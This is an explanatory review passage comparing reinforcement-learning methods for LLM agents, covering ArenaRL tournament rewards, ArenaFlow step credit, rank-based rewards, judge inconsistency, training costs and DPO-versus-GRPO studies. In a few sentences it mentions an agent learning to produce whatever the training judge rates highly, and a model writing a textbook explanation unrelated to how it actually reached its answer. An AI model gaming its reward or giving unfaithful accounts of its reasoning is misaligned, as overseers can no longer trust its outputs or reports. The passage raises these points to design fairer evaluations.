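Zhang and colleagues checked the model judges against people and found 73.9% agreement. Random errors by the judges would tend to shrink the gap between methods, so they can't explain ArenaRL's lead. Systematic errors could explain it if the judges and people disagreed mostly about the kind of plan ArenaRL learned to write, and the overall agreement rate can't rule that out. A more direct check would be to have people compare ArenaRL's plans with GRPO's without knowing which method produced each plan.

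ArenaRL also did better on three writing benchmarks, where judges graded each text separately. It averaged 80.3, while GRPO averaged 73.6 and imitation alone 72.2. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend entirely on being evaluated by comparison.

The baselines' judge apparently scored each attempt only once, while ArenaRL uses 28 judge calls to make 14 comparisons in two orders each. With 28 calls, a judge could score each of eight attempts three or four times, and averaging those scores would nearly halve the random noise. That would have been a fairer baseline, although averaging wouldn't correct a bias or help if the judge gives every plan 0.85.

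Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, ran a better-controlled test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter research agent with the same judge, data and number of training steps for each method, and changed only how the judge's feedback became a reward. Their tournaments split attempts into groups of two or four, let half of each group advance, and repeat the process up to eight times with new draws. Scores on Deep Research Bench, where the untrained model got 32.1, were:

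| Source of the reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, scores for each criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| GDPO, scores for each criterion | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Every pair | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises each criterion's scores separately before combining them. After two passes it did as well as comparing every pair, so some of the apparent weakness of scoring may come from how GRPO combines scores. The best tournament beat GDPO by more than four points, but the average tournament beat it by only about one.

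The results also varied unexpectedly between settings. With groups of two, repeating the tournament three times gave 52.3 after the first pass, but repeating it four times gave 46.3. More repeats should make the ranking more accurate, so the drop suggests that much of the variation is chance. Each setting had one training run, and the model that judged the training also judged the results.

On chat and writing tasks, scoring works much better than it did on Open-Travel. In *RankBuffer* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks rose from 35.0 to 53.1 with GRPO and judge scores, and to 57.3 with rankings. Scores therefore achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that rankings did. Here too, the same model judged both training and evaluation. Overall, the evidence suggests that ranking usually helps, but rarely as much as it did in ArenaRL.

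### The price of comparisons

A knockout with seeding needs $2(N-1)$ comparisons, and comparing every pair needs $N(N-1)/2$. For 16 attempts, that is 30 against 120. Zhang, Ding and colleagues measured the cost on Open-Travel for eight requests with 16 attempts each:

| Method | Judge calls | Judge tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with scores | 128 | 0.29 million | 57 minutes |
| ArenaRL | 240 | 1.52 million | 1 hour 16 minutes |
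| Pref-GRPO | 960 | 3.87 million | 2 hours 2 minutes |

ArenaRL made less than twice as many calls as GRPO but used five times as many tokens, because its judge reads two whole attempts at a time.

The number of judge calls can be a poor guide to training time. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a single tournament among eight attempts needed seven calls, one fewer than scoring each attempt separately. Yet training took about 60 hours with the tournament and 11 with scores. One reason is that each round of a tournament has to wait for the previous one to finish, whereas a judge can score all the attempts at once.

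Slow attempts cause another delay, because a tournament can't finish without them. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) starts judging before the whole group is ready by immediately comparing each new attempt with the best, worst and median attempts so far. It then estimates each attempt's underlying strength from the results and scales the strengths to rewards between 0 and 1.

RankBuffer reduces the judge's work by reusing old responses. For each request, it stores a few responses ordered from worst to best. The judge decides where each new response belongs in that order, and these judgements can run in parallel. New responses need to be compared with each other only if they belong in the same place in the order. In its tests, RankBuffer nearly matched the best ranking method while using less than half as many judge tokens. It is less suited to an agent that rarely sees the same request twice, because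 the stored responses apply to only one request.

### From ranks to steps

ArenaRL gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, as basic GRPO does. ArenaFlow, from September 2026, asks the judge for more information in each comparison. The judge names the winner and also lists the pivotal steps that helped it win. A step $k$ in attempt $i$ then gets

$$A_i^k = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\, g_i^k$$

where $g_i^k$ runs from 0 for steps the judge never named to 1 for the attempt's most important step. Steps named in later rounds count for more, since they helped to beat stronger opponents.

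Suppose the winning Lisbon plan has an advantage of +1.53, and the judge names its street-gradient check in all three rounds but its tram-fare search only in the first. If each round has $e^{1/3}$ times the weight of the one before, $g$ is 1 for the gradient check and 0.23 for the tram search. The gradient check then gets an advantage of +3.06, the tram search +1.88 and every other step +1.53. Negative advantages don't change, so ArenaFlow still can't penalize the hotel booking that ruined a losing plan more than that plan's other steps.

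ArenaFlow also has the judge write down strategies from successful attempts. It stores them as "skills", tracks which ones contribute to wins, and adds the three most suitable to the agent's instructions for each new request. Without imitation training first, ArenaFlow won 55.4% of comparisons on Open-Travel and ArenaRL won 35.9%. Removing step-level credit lowered ArenaFlow's result to 48.6%, while removing the skill memory lowered it to 41.2%. More of the gain therefore seems to come from the written advice than from step-level credit.

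The judge identified pivotal steps with reasonable accuracy. In a sample of 200 comparisons, human annotators also marked 82% of the steps it named as pivotal, and it found 77% of all the steps they marked. The extra feedback added little overhead, raising the number of judge calls from 240 to 248 and the number of tokens by about 30%.

### What ranks leave out

Rankings discard the size of the gaps between plans. Suppose four plans deserve scores of 90, 60, 59 and 58. With accurate scores, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.73, −0.50, −0.58 and −0.65, which reflect one good plan and three mediocre ones. With ranks, the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The second plan now gets a positive advantage, and the fourth gets a large penalty for being two points worse than the second. RRC is designed to preserve some information about margins. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth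 Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) ranks programs by how well they solve optimisation problems and gives the winner extra weight.

A ranking without ties places one plan above another even when they are equally good. If the judge settles close cases by length or confident wording, training makes plans longer or more confidently worded. In ArenaRL's published algorithm, when two plans get the same score, the second one listed wins, which in the first round is the lower seed.

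One remedy is to give tied attempts their average rank, as the method for optimisation problems does. GRPO then makes no update if every attempt ties. But the developer has to decide which differences are too small to count. When RankBuffer treated all responses in the same gap as tied, its average score fell from 57.3 to 54.3, so some of those small differences were worth learning from.

**Ranks don't show whether the best attempt is good.** GRPO reinforces the best of eight bad plans whether it learns from scores or ranks, but a developer using scores can at least see that the scores are low. Rank rewards average 0.5 in every group, so they can't show whether the agent is improving. Yang and colleagues therefore used a separate benchmark to track progress.

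Comparing new plans with a fixed older plan would show progress for a while. Jia and colleagues rejected this as a source of training rewards because the model soon surpasses the old reference. RankBuffer updates its stored responses, adding new ones when they beat the best so far. For the Lisbon agent, a script could also check the budget and rank every plan that fails below every plan that passes. That wouldn't help when all eight fail, so the developer should record how many pass.

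It may also be possible to improve the scores. *IRPM* (2026) argues that pairwise judges are awkward for reinforcement learning because their preferences still have to be converted into numbers. It instead uses preference pairs to train a judge that scores each response separately, which takes less computation than comparing responses in pairs.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A ranking assumes that the judge's choices fit into a single order, but those of model judges sometimes don't. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts in all four settings it tested. Cycles were generally more common when the compared models were closer in quality, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, produced more of them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that letting a judge reason before comparing made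 its verdicts more accurate but less consistent with a single order.

When comparisons form a cycle, the winner of a knockout tournament can depend on the first-round pairings. Suppose plan A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Whichever of A, B and C is paired with D in the first round wins the tournament. For example, if A is paired with D, B eliminates C and then loses to A in the final. Comparing every pair would show that A, B and C are tied with two wins each, but the knockout produces a single winner, and GRPO reinforces it.

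Cycles are most likely among plans of similar quality, where scores are also unreliable. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested model judges on attempts to land a simulated spacecraft and found that they did little better than chance on near ties, whether they scored, ranked or compared the attempts. Having several judges vote could help, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds an estimate of how reliable each judge is. But if the judges can't tell two plans apart, it is probably best to skip the update. A developer can find such cases by repeating a sample of comparisons and checking how often the verdict changes.

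## What do direct comparisons show about results and cost?

Training an agent has four kinds of cost. Running attempts in the environment takes model time, tool fees and waiting. Judgements cost money whether they come from people or from a model. Updating the weights then takes training compute, and engineers have to run the environment during training and find settings that work. GRPO and DPO differ in how much of each they need, so which method is cheaper depends on prices as well as on the algorithm.

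### A budget for the Lisbon agent

Suppose a developer has three ways to train the Lisbon agent and expects each to produce an equally good one. The prices are invented:

- With offline DPO, the starting model makes two attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Experts compare each pair for €10, which is 15 minutes at €40 an hour, and the model trains on the pairs three times.
- With online DPO, the model works through 6,000 requests, with two fresh attempts at each. A model judge compares every pair in both orders, at €0.10 per comparison.
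- With GRPO, the model works through 2,000 requests, with eight attempts at each. The judge scores each attempt for €0.05, half the price of a comparison because it reads one attempt instead of two.

Training on an attempt costs €0.02 each time. Both online methods also need €5,000 of extra engineering, because the environment has to run throughout training.

| | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO |
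|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
| Judgements | €10,000 | €1,200 | €800 |
| Training compute | €120 | €240 | €320 |
| Extra engineering | – | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Total if an attempt costs €0.02 | €10,160 | €6,680 | €6,440 |
| Total if an attempt costs €0.20 | €10,520 | €8,840 | €9,320 |
| Total if an attempt costs €1 | €12,120 | €18,440 | €22,120 |

GRPO is cheapest when an attempt costs less than €0.08, online DPO when it costs between €0.08 and about €0.37, and offline DPO when it costs more than that.

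These thresholds depend on the assumptions. GRPO would need far fewer attempts if groups of two worked as well for travel plans as they did for mathematics. If a model judge labelled the stored pairs, offline DPO's judging bill would fall from €10,000 to €200, making it the cheapest of the three at any price. That result would still depend on all three agents turning out equally good, which is doubtful because offline DPO achieved only about half of online DPO's improvement in most of Lanchantin and colleagues' tests.

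### What generating attempts costs in practice

Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2026), in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds*, timed GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. Generating attempts took at least half of the training time, and above a certain batch size, generation time grew in proportion to the number of attempts. The share is probably higher for agents, which must also wait for their tools.

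Jiang and colleagues reduce the computation GRPO needs by making a few attempts at every problem, then more at those whose scores vary most. In the best case, this reached the target accuracy in mathematics with 43% of the attempts that other methods needed. In coding, it matched GRPO's final result with 67% of the attempts. They also found that the first pass through the data can produce about 80% of the final improvement in small models, so the computation GRPO needs depends heavily on when the developer stops training.

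*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) gives training times for both families, although it used them for different purposes. Training 7-billion-parameter models with DAPO, the GRPO variant, took up to 24 hours on 64 chips. DPO, which taught a model to avoid unnecessary tool calls, took about six hours. That is about a quarter of the computation if DPO also ran on 64 chips, and about 3% if it ran on eight. The six hours don't include producing the attempts in DPO's pairs.

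### Serving simulated customers

The comparison closest to the Lisbon agent is on τ-bench retail, where an agent uses a shop's tools to help simulated customers over many turns. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) trained models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters on τ-bench retail and on StableToolBench, a test of choosing and calling tools.

Their own method starts from an expert's attempts. At each step, the model proposes four actions but doesn't carry them out. The method discards any proposal equivalent to the expert's action and pairs the most probable remaining proposal with the expert's action. If the expert booked a hotel on a flat street and the model would most likely have booked the one on the staircase, those two bookings form a pair. Training uses DPO's loss plus ordinary imitation, and the model makes new proposals in each of five rounds.

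Average success rates over three runs, in percent, were:

| Method | τ-bench, 2B | τ-bench, 4B | τ-bench, 9B | StableToolBench, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 | 78.5 |
| ETO (DPO on whole attempts) | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 | 92.5 |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 | 88.6 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 | 94.1 |

On τ-bench with the largest model, Agentic-DPO and GRPO effectively tied, since the gap was 1.4 points and the standard deviations were 3.5 and 2.5. An Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an imitation step. A GRPO step took 13.6 times as long as an imitation step and needed fresh conversations each time. The total cost also depends on the number of steps and the price of the expert's attempts.

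ETO's results suggest that DPO's loss alone is not enough to outperform GRPO. ETO scored below GRPO on τ-bench at every model size, and its standard deviation with the largest model was 11.8 points. Agentic-DPO differs from GRPO both in its loss and in comparing single actions instead of whole attempts, so a version of GRPO with step-level credit, such as GiGPO, would have been a fairer comparison.

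GRPO was also at a disadvantage because each group had only four attempts. Chen and Yuille attribute its weaker results on StableToolBench to unanimous groups, in which the attempts are all right or all wrong. For a model that is right 88.6% of the time, at least 62% of groups of four are unanimous, compared with at least 38% of groups of eight.

Like other methods built on an expert's attempts, Agentic-DPO gives the agent no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Chen and Yuille accept that tasks that require exploring far beyond the expert's data may still need online training.

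### Writing plans and choosing configurations

Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*, split the work between two models. A 14-billion-parameter language model writes a plan, and a separate agent carries it out in a simplified version of the game Minecraft. Because the game is random, the agent tries each plan many times, and the share of successes becomes the plan's score. Their system uses DPO to train the planner on pairs of better and worse plans for the same instruction. As a test, they replaced DPO with GRPO:

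| Planner | Success rate | Instructions never solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.11 | 234 |
| DPO | 0.21 | 166 |
| GRPO | 0.18 | 175 |

Volovikova and colleagues think DPO did better because the size of the rewards varies between instructions, while the planner only has to rank plans for the same instruction. This explanation is weak for standard GRPO, because its advantages don't depend on the scale of each instruction's rewards. The difference could also come from tuning, since they list training settings for DPO but not for GRPO. They also give no margin of error for this comparison, and the two methods differ by only nine unsolved instructions.

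The choice between the methods hardly affected the total compute here. Training the agent that carries out the plans took about 120 GPU-hours, while all the work on the language model took about 32. Halving the GPU-hours spent on fine-tuning the planner would have saved only about a tenth of the total.

In *Learning to Configure Agentic AI Systems*, Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake (2026) trained a small controller, rather than the language model itself, to choose a workflow, tools, token limits and instructions for each question. On grade-school mathematics problems, the controller reached 85.7% accuracy when trained with PPO, 81.2% with GRPO and 79.8% with DPO.

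DPO also needed three times as many interactions, because the controller had to try configurations before anyone could label one as better. Labels were noisy when two configurations earned similar rewards. DPO saves attempts when suitable pairs already exist, but collecting them can take more attempts than DPO saves in training.

The ranking of PPO and GRPO varies even within this paper. In another set of results on the same kind of problem, PPO beat GRPO by 87.6% to 82.3% when the controller directed a Qwen model, but GRPO won by 88.9% to 85.5% when it directed a Gemini model. A small network that picks from a menu is also very different from a language model that starts with a lot of knowledge about its task, so these results are weak evidence about training the Lisbon agent.

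### Long reasoning

Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026), in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, compared DPO, Step-DPO and GRPO as baselines for a method of their own. Step-DPO learns from pairs of alternative next steps in the same partial solution. All three baselines started from the same fine-tuned models and had the same data budget. Average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, science and logic was:

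| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on whole answers | 42.0 | 53.4 | 51.6 |
| Step-DPO | 47.8 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| GRPO | 48.4 | 59.9 | 60.0 |

Step-DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other for every model, while DPO on whole answers scored 6 to 8 points below GRPO. This matches the pattern on τ-bench, although here the model did not interact with an environment.

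Two methods with the same data budget can require different amounts of computation. To compare two steps, Xiong and colleagues estimate how often each leads to a correct answer by finishing the solution eight times. They do this at four points in each solution, so one problem needs 64 completions if each step gets its own eight. A small model writes the completions for the easier tests, which reduces the computation. Even so, Step-DPO may have generated more text than GRPO to reach the same accuracy.

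In *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) compared the methods on grade-school mathematics with four sizes of Qwen model. Accuracy in percent was:

| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 31.5 | 16.5 | 43.5 | 74.0 |
| GRPO | 25.0 | 5.5 | 72.0 | 75.5 |

The test had 200 questions, so the gap at 14 billion parameters is three questions. The gap at 7 billion is far too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen, but the loss function may not be the cause, because the training setups also differed. The DPO run used three passes through about 1,200 ready-made pairs. The GRPO run used one pass through a similar number of ordinary problems, with separate rewards for the right format and the right answer.

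Both methods also used the same learning rate at every model size, and both did worse with 3 billion parameters than with 1.5 billion. Mohammadi and colleagues reasonably take the drop as a sign of unsuitable settings. They give no scores for the untrained models, so their results can't show whether either method improved accuracy.

The comparison mainly concerned faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. On a test of whether explanations logically imply a reference explanation, the largest model scored 0.491 after GRPO training and 0.314 after DPO training. A model judge gave the explanations 0.748 and 0.576, respectively.

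But these measure how good an explanation is. A model could find an answer one way and then write out a different, textbook solution that scores well on both. A better test of faithfulness is to plant a misleading hint in the question and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions the hint. The results therefore support only the claim that GRPO's explanations were better at this size.

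### When is GRPO worth adding?

Developers usually fine-tune on good examples first, so they often have to decide whether to pay for GRPO afterwards. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?* (August 2026) studies this question for structured generation, where the output must follow a set format, and controls for difficulty. It concludes that room for improvement after fine-tuning isn't enough by itself to make GRPO worthwhile.

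One likely reason is that a model with a lot of room to improve may fail every attempt at a task, which gives GRPO no signal from that task. Before a full run, a developer can have the model attempt each of a few hundred requests eight times and count how many groups of eight contain different scores. If a model judge assigns the scores, the differences also have to be larger than the judge's noise.

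Which method performs better can also depend on the compute budget. *To Critic or Not to Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs, on tasks ranging from simulated control problems to agents working in a computer terminal. PPO generally led with small batches, and GRPO caught up as batches grew, though it needed larger batches on longer and more complex tasks. When compute was scarce, PPO's critic justified the extra compute it used because it reduced the number of attempts needed. When compute was plentiful, GRPO could match PPO while using less of it.

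If Wei and colleagues had tested only one batch size, they could have concluded that either method was better, depending on the size they chose. No comparison of GRPO and DPO seems to match the scale of their study, and nearly all tested a single budget.

### Why the results conflict

The results conflict partly because the name DPO is used for methods that learn from different data. DPO on whole attempts did clearly worse than GRPO on τ-bench and in long reasoning, while DPO on single steps roughly matched it. Truong and colleagues' matched-step DPO even beat a version of GRPO that gave every step the same reward. Volovikova and colleagues' planner also fits this pattern, because it writes each plan in one go, so credit doesn't have to be divided among steps.

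Tuning probably also affects the results. In three of the studies, the method that won was the one the researchers had built their own system on: Agentic-DPO for Chen and Yuille, DPO for Volovikova and colleagues, and PPO for Taparia and colleagues. The researchers may have chosen those methods because the methods worked well, but people also tend to spend more time tuning their own system than its rivals.

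Mohammadi and colleagues' results with 3-billion-parameter models show that using the same settings for both methods doesn't solve this problem. GRPO in particular can be hard to set up. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a language model for statistics, reports several problems after trying three configurations of GRPO, and better results with DPO.

Many of the margins are also smaller than the variation between runs. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which trains agents to use tools while talking to simulated users, plain GRPO scored 70.5 on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.8. If two equally good methods both varied that much, single runs of each would differ by more than three points over half the time. A baseline may also score lower because of a specific fault that has little to do with its loss function. In one condition of the same study, about 70% of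 the GRPO agent's conversations contained an exactly repeated tool call, and most of those ran until they hit the turn limit.

All these comparisons are also limited by their model sizes and tasks. The largest language model had 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and nearly every task had a result that a program could check, such as a correct answer or a completed order. The ArenaRL experiments used open-ended travel plans but didn't include DPO. The best evidence on open-ended work is still Lanchantin and colleagues' single-turn experiment, in which online DPO did slightly better than GRPO on most measures.

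### A fair experiment

In a fair test for the Lisbon agent, every method would start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same requests and judge. The test would compare offline, semi-online and online DPO with two versions of GRPO, one using fresh attempts and the other refreshing its attempts as rarely as semi-online DPO does. Including both versions would separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. The test would also give step-level credit to all methods or to none.

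Each method would get the same amount of money to cover attempts, judgements and compute, and the same number of trial runs for tuning. The researchers would repeat the comparison at several budgets, since the ranking might change. People who don't know which method produced each plan would then compare the plans, because an agent can learn to produce whatever the judge used in training rates highly.

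The number of runs needed is the main obstacle. With a standard deviation of 3.8 points between runs, detecting a true three-point difference four times out of five takes about 25 runs of each method. In the Lisbon example, at €0.20 per attempt, 25 runs each of online DPO and GRPO would cost about €204,000, not counting engineering or tuning. Detecting a ten-point difference would take only about four runs of each, for about €33,000.
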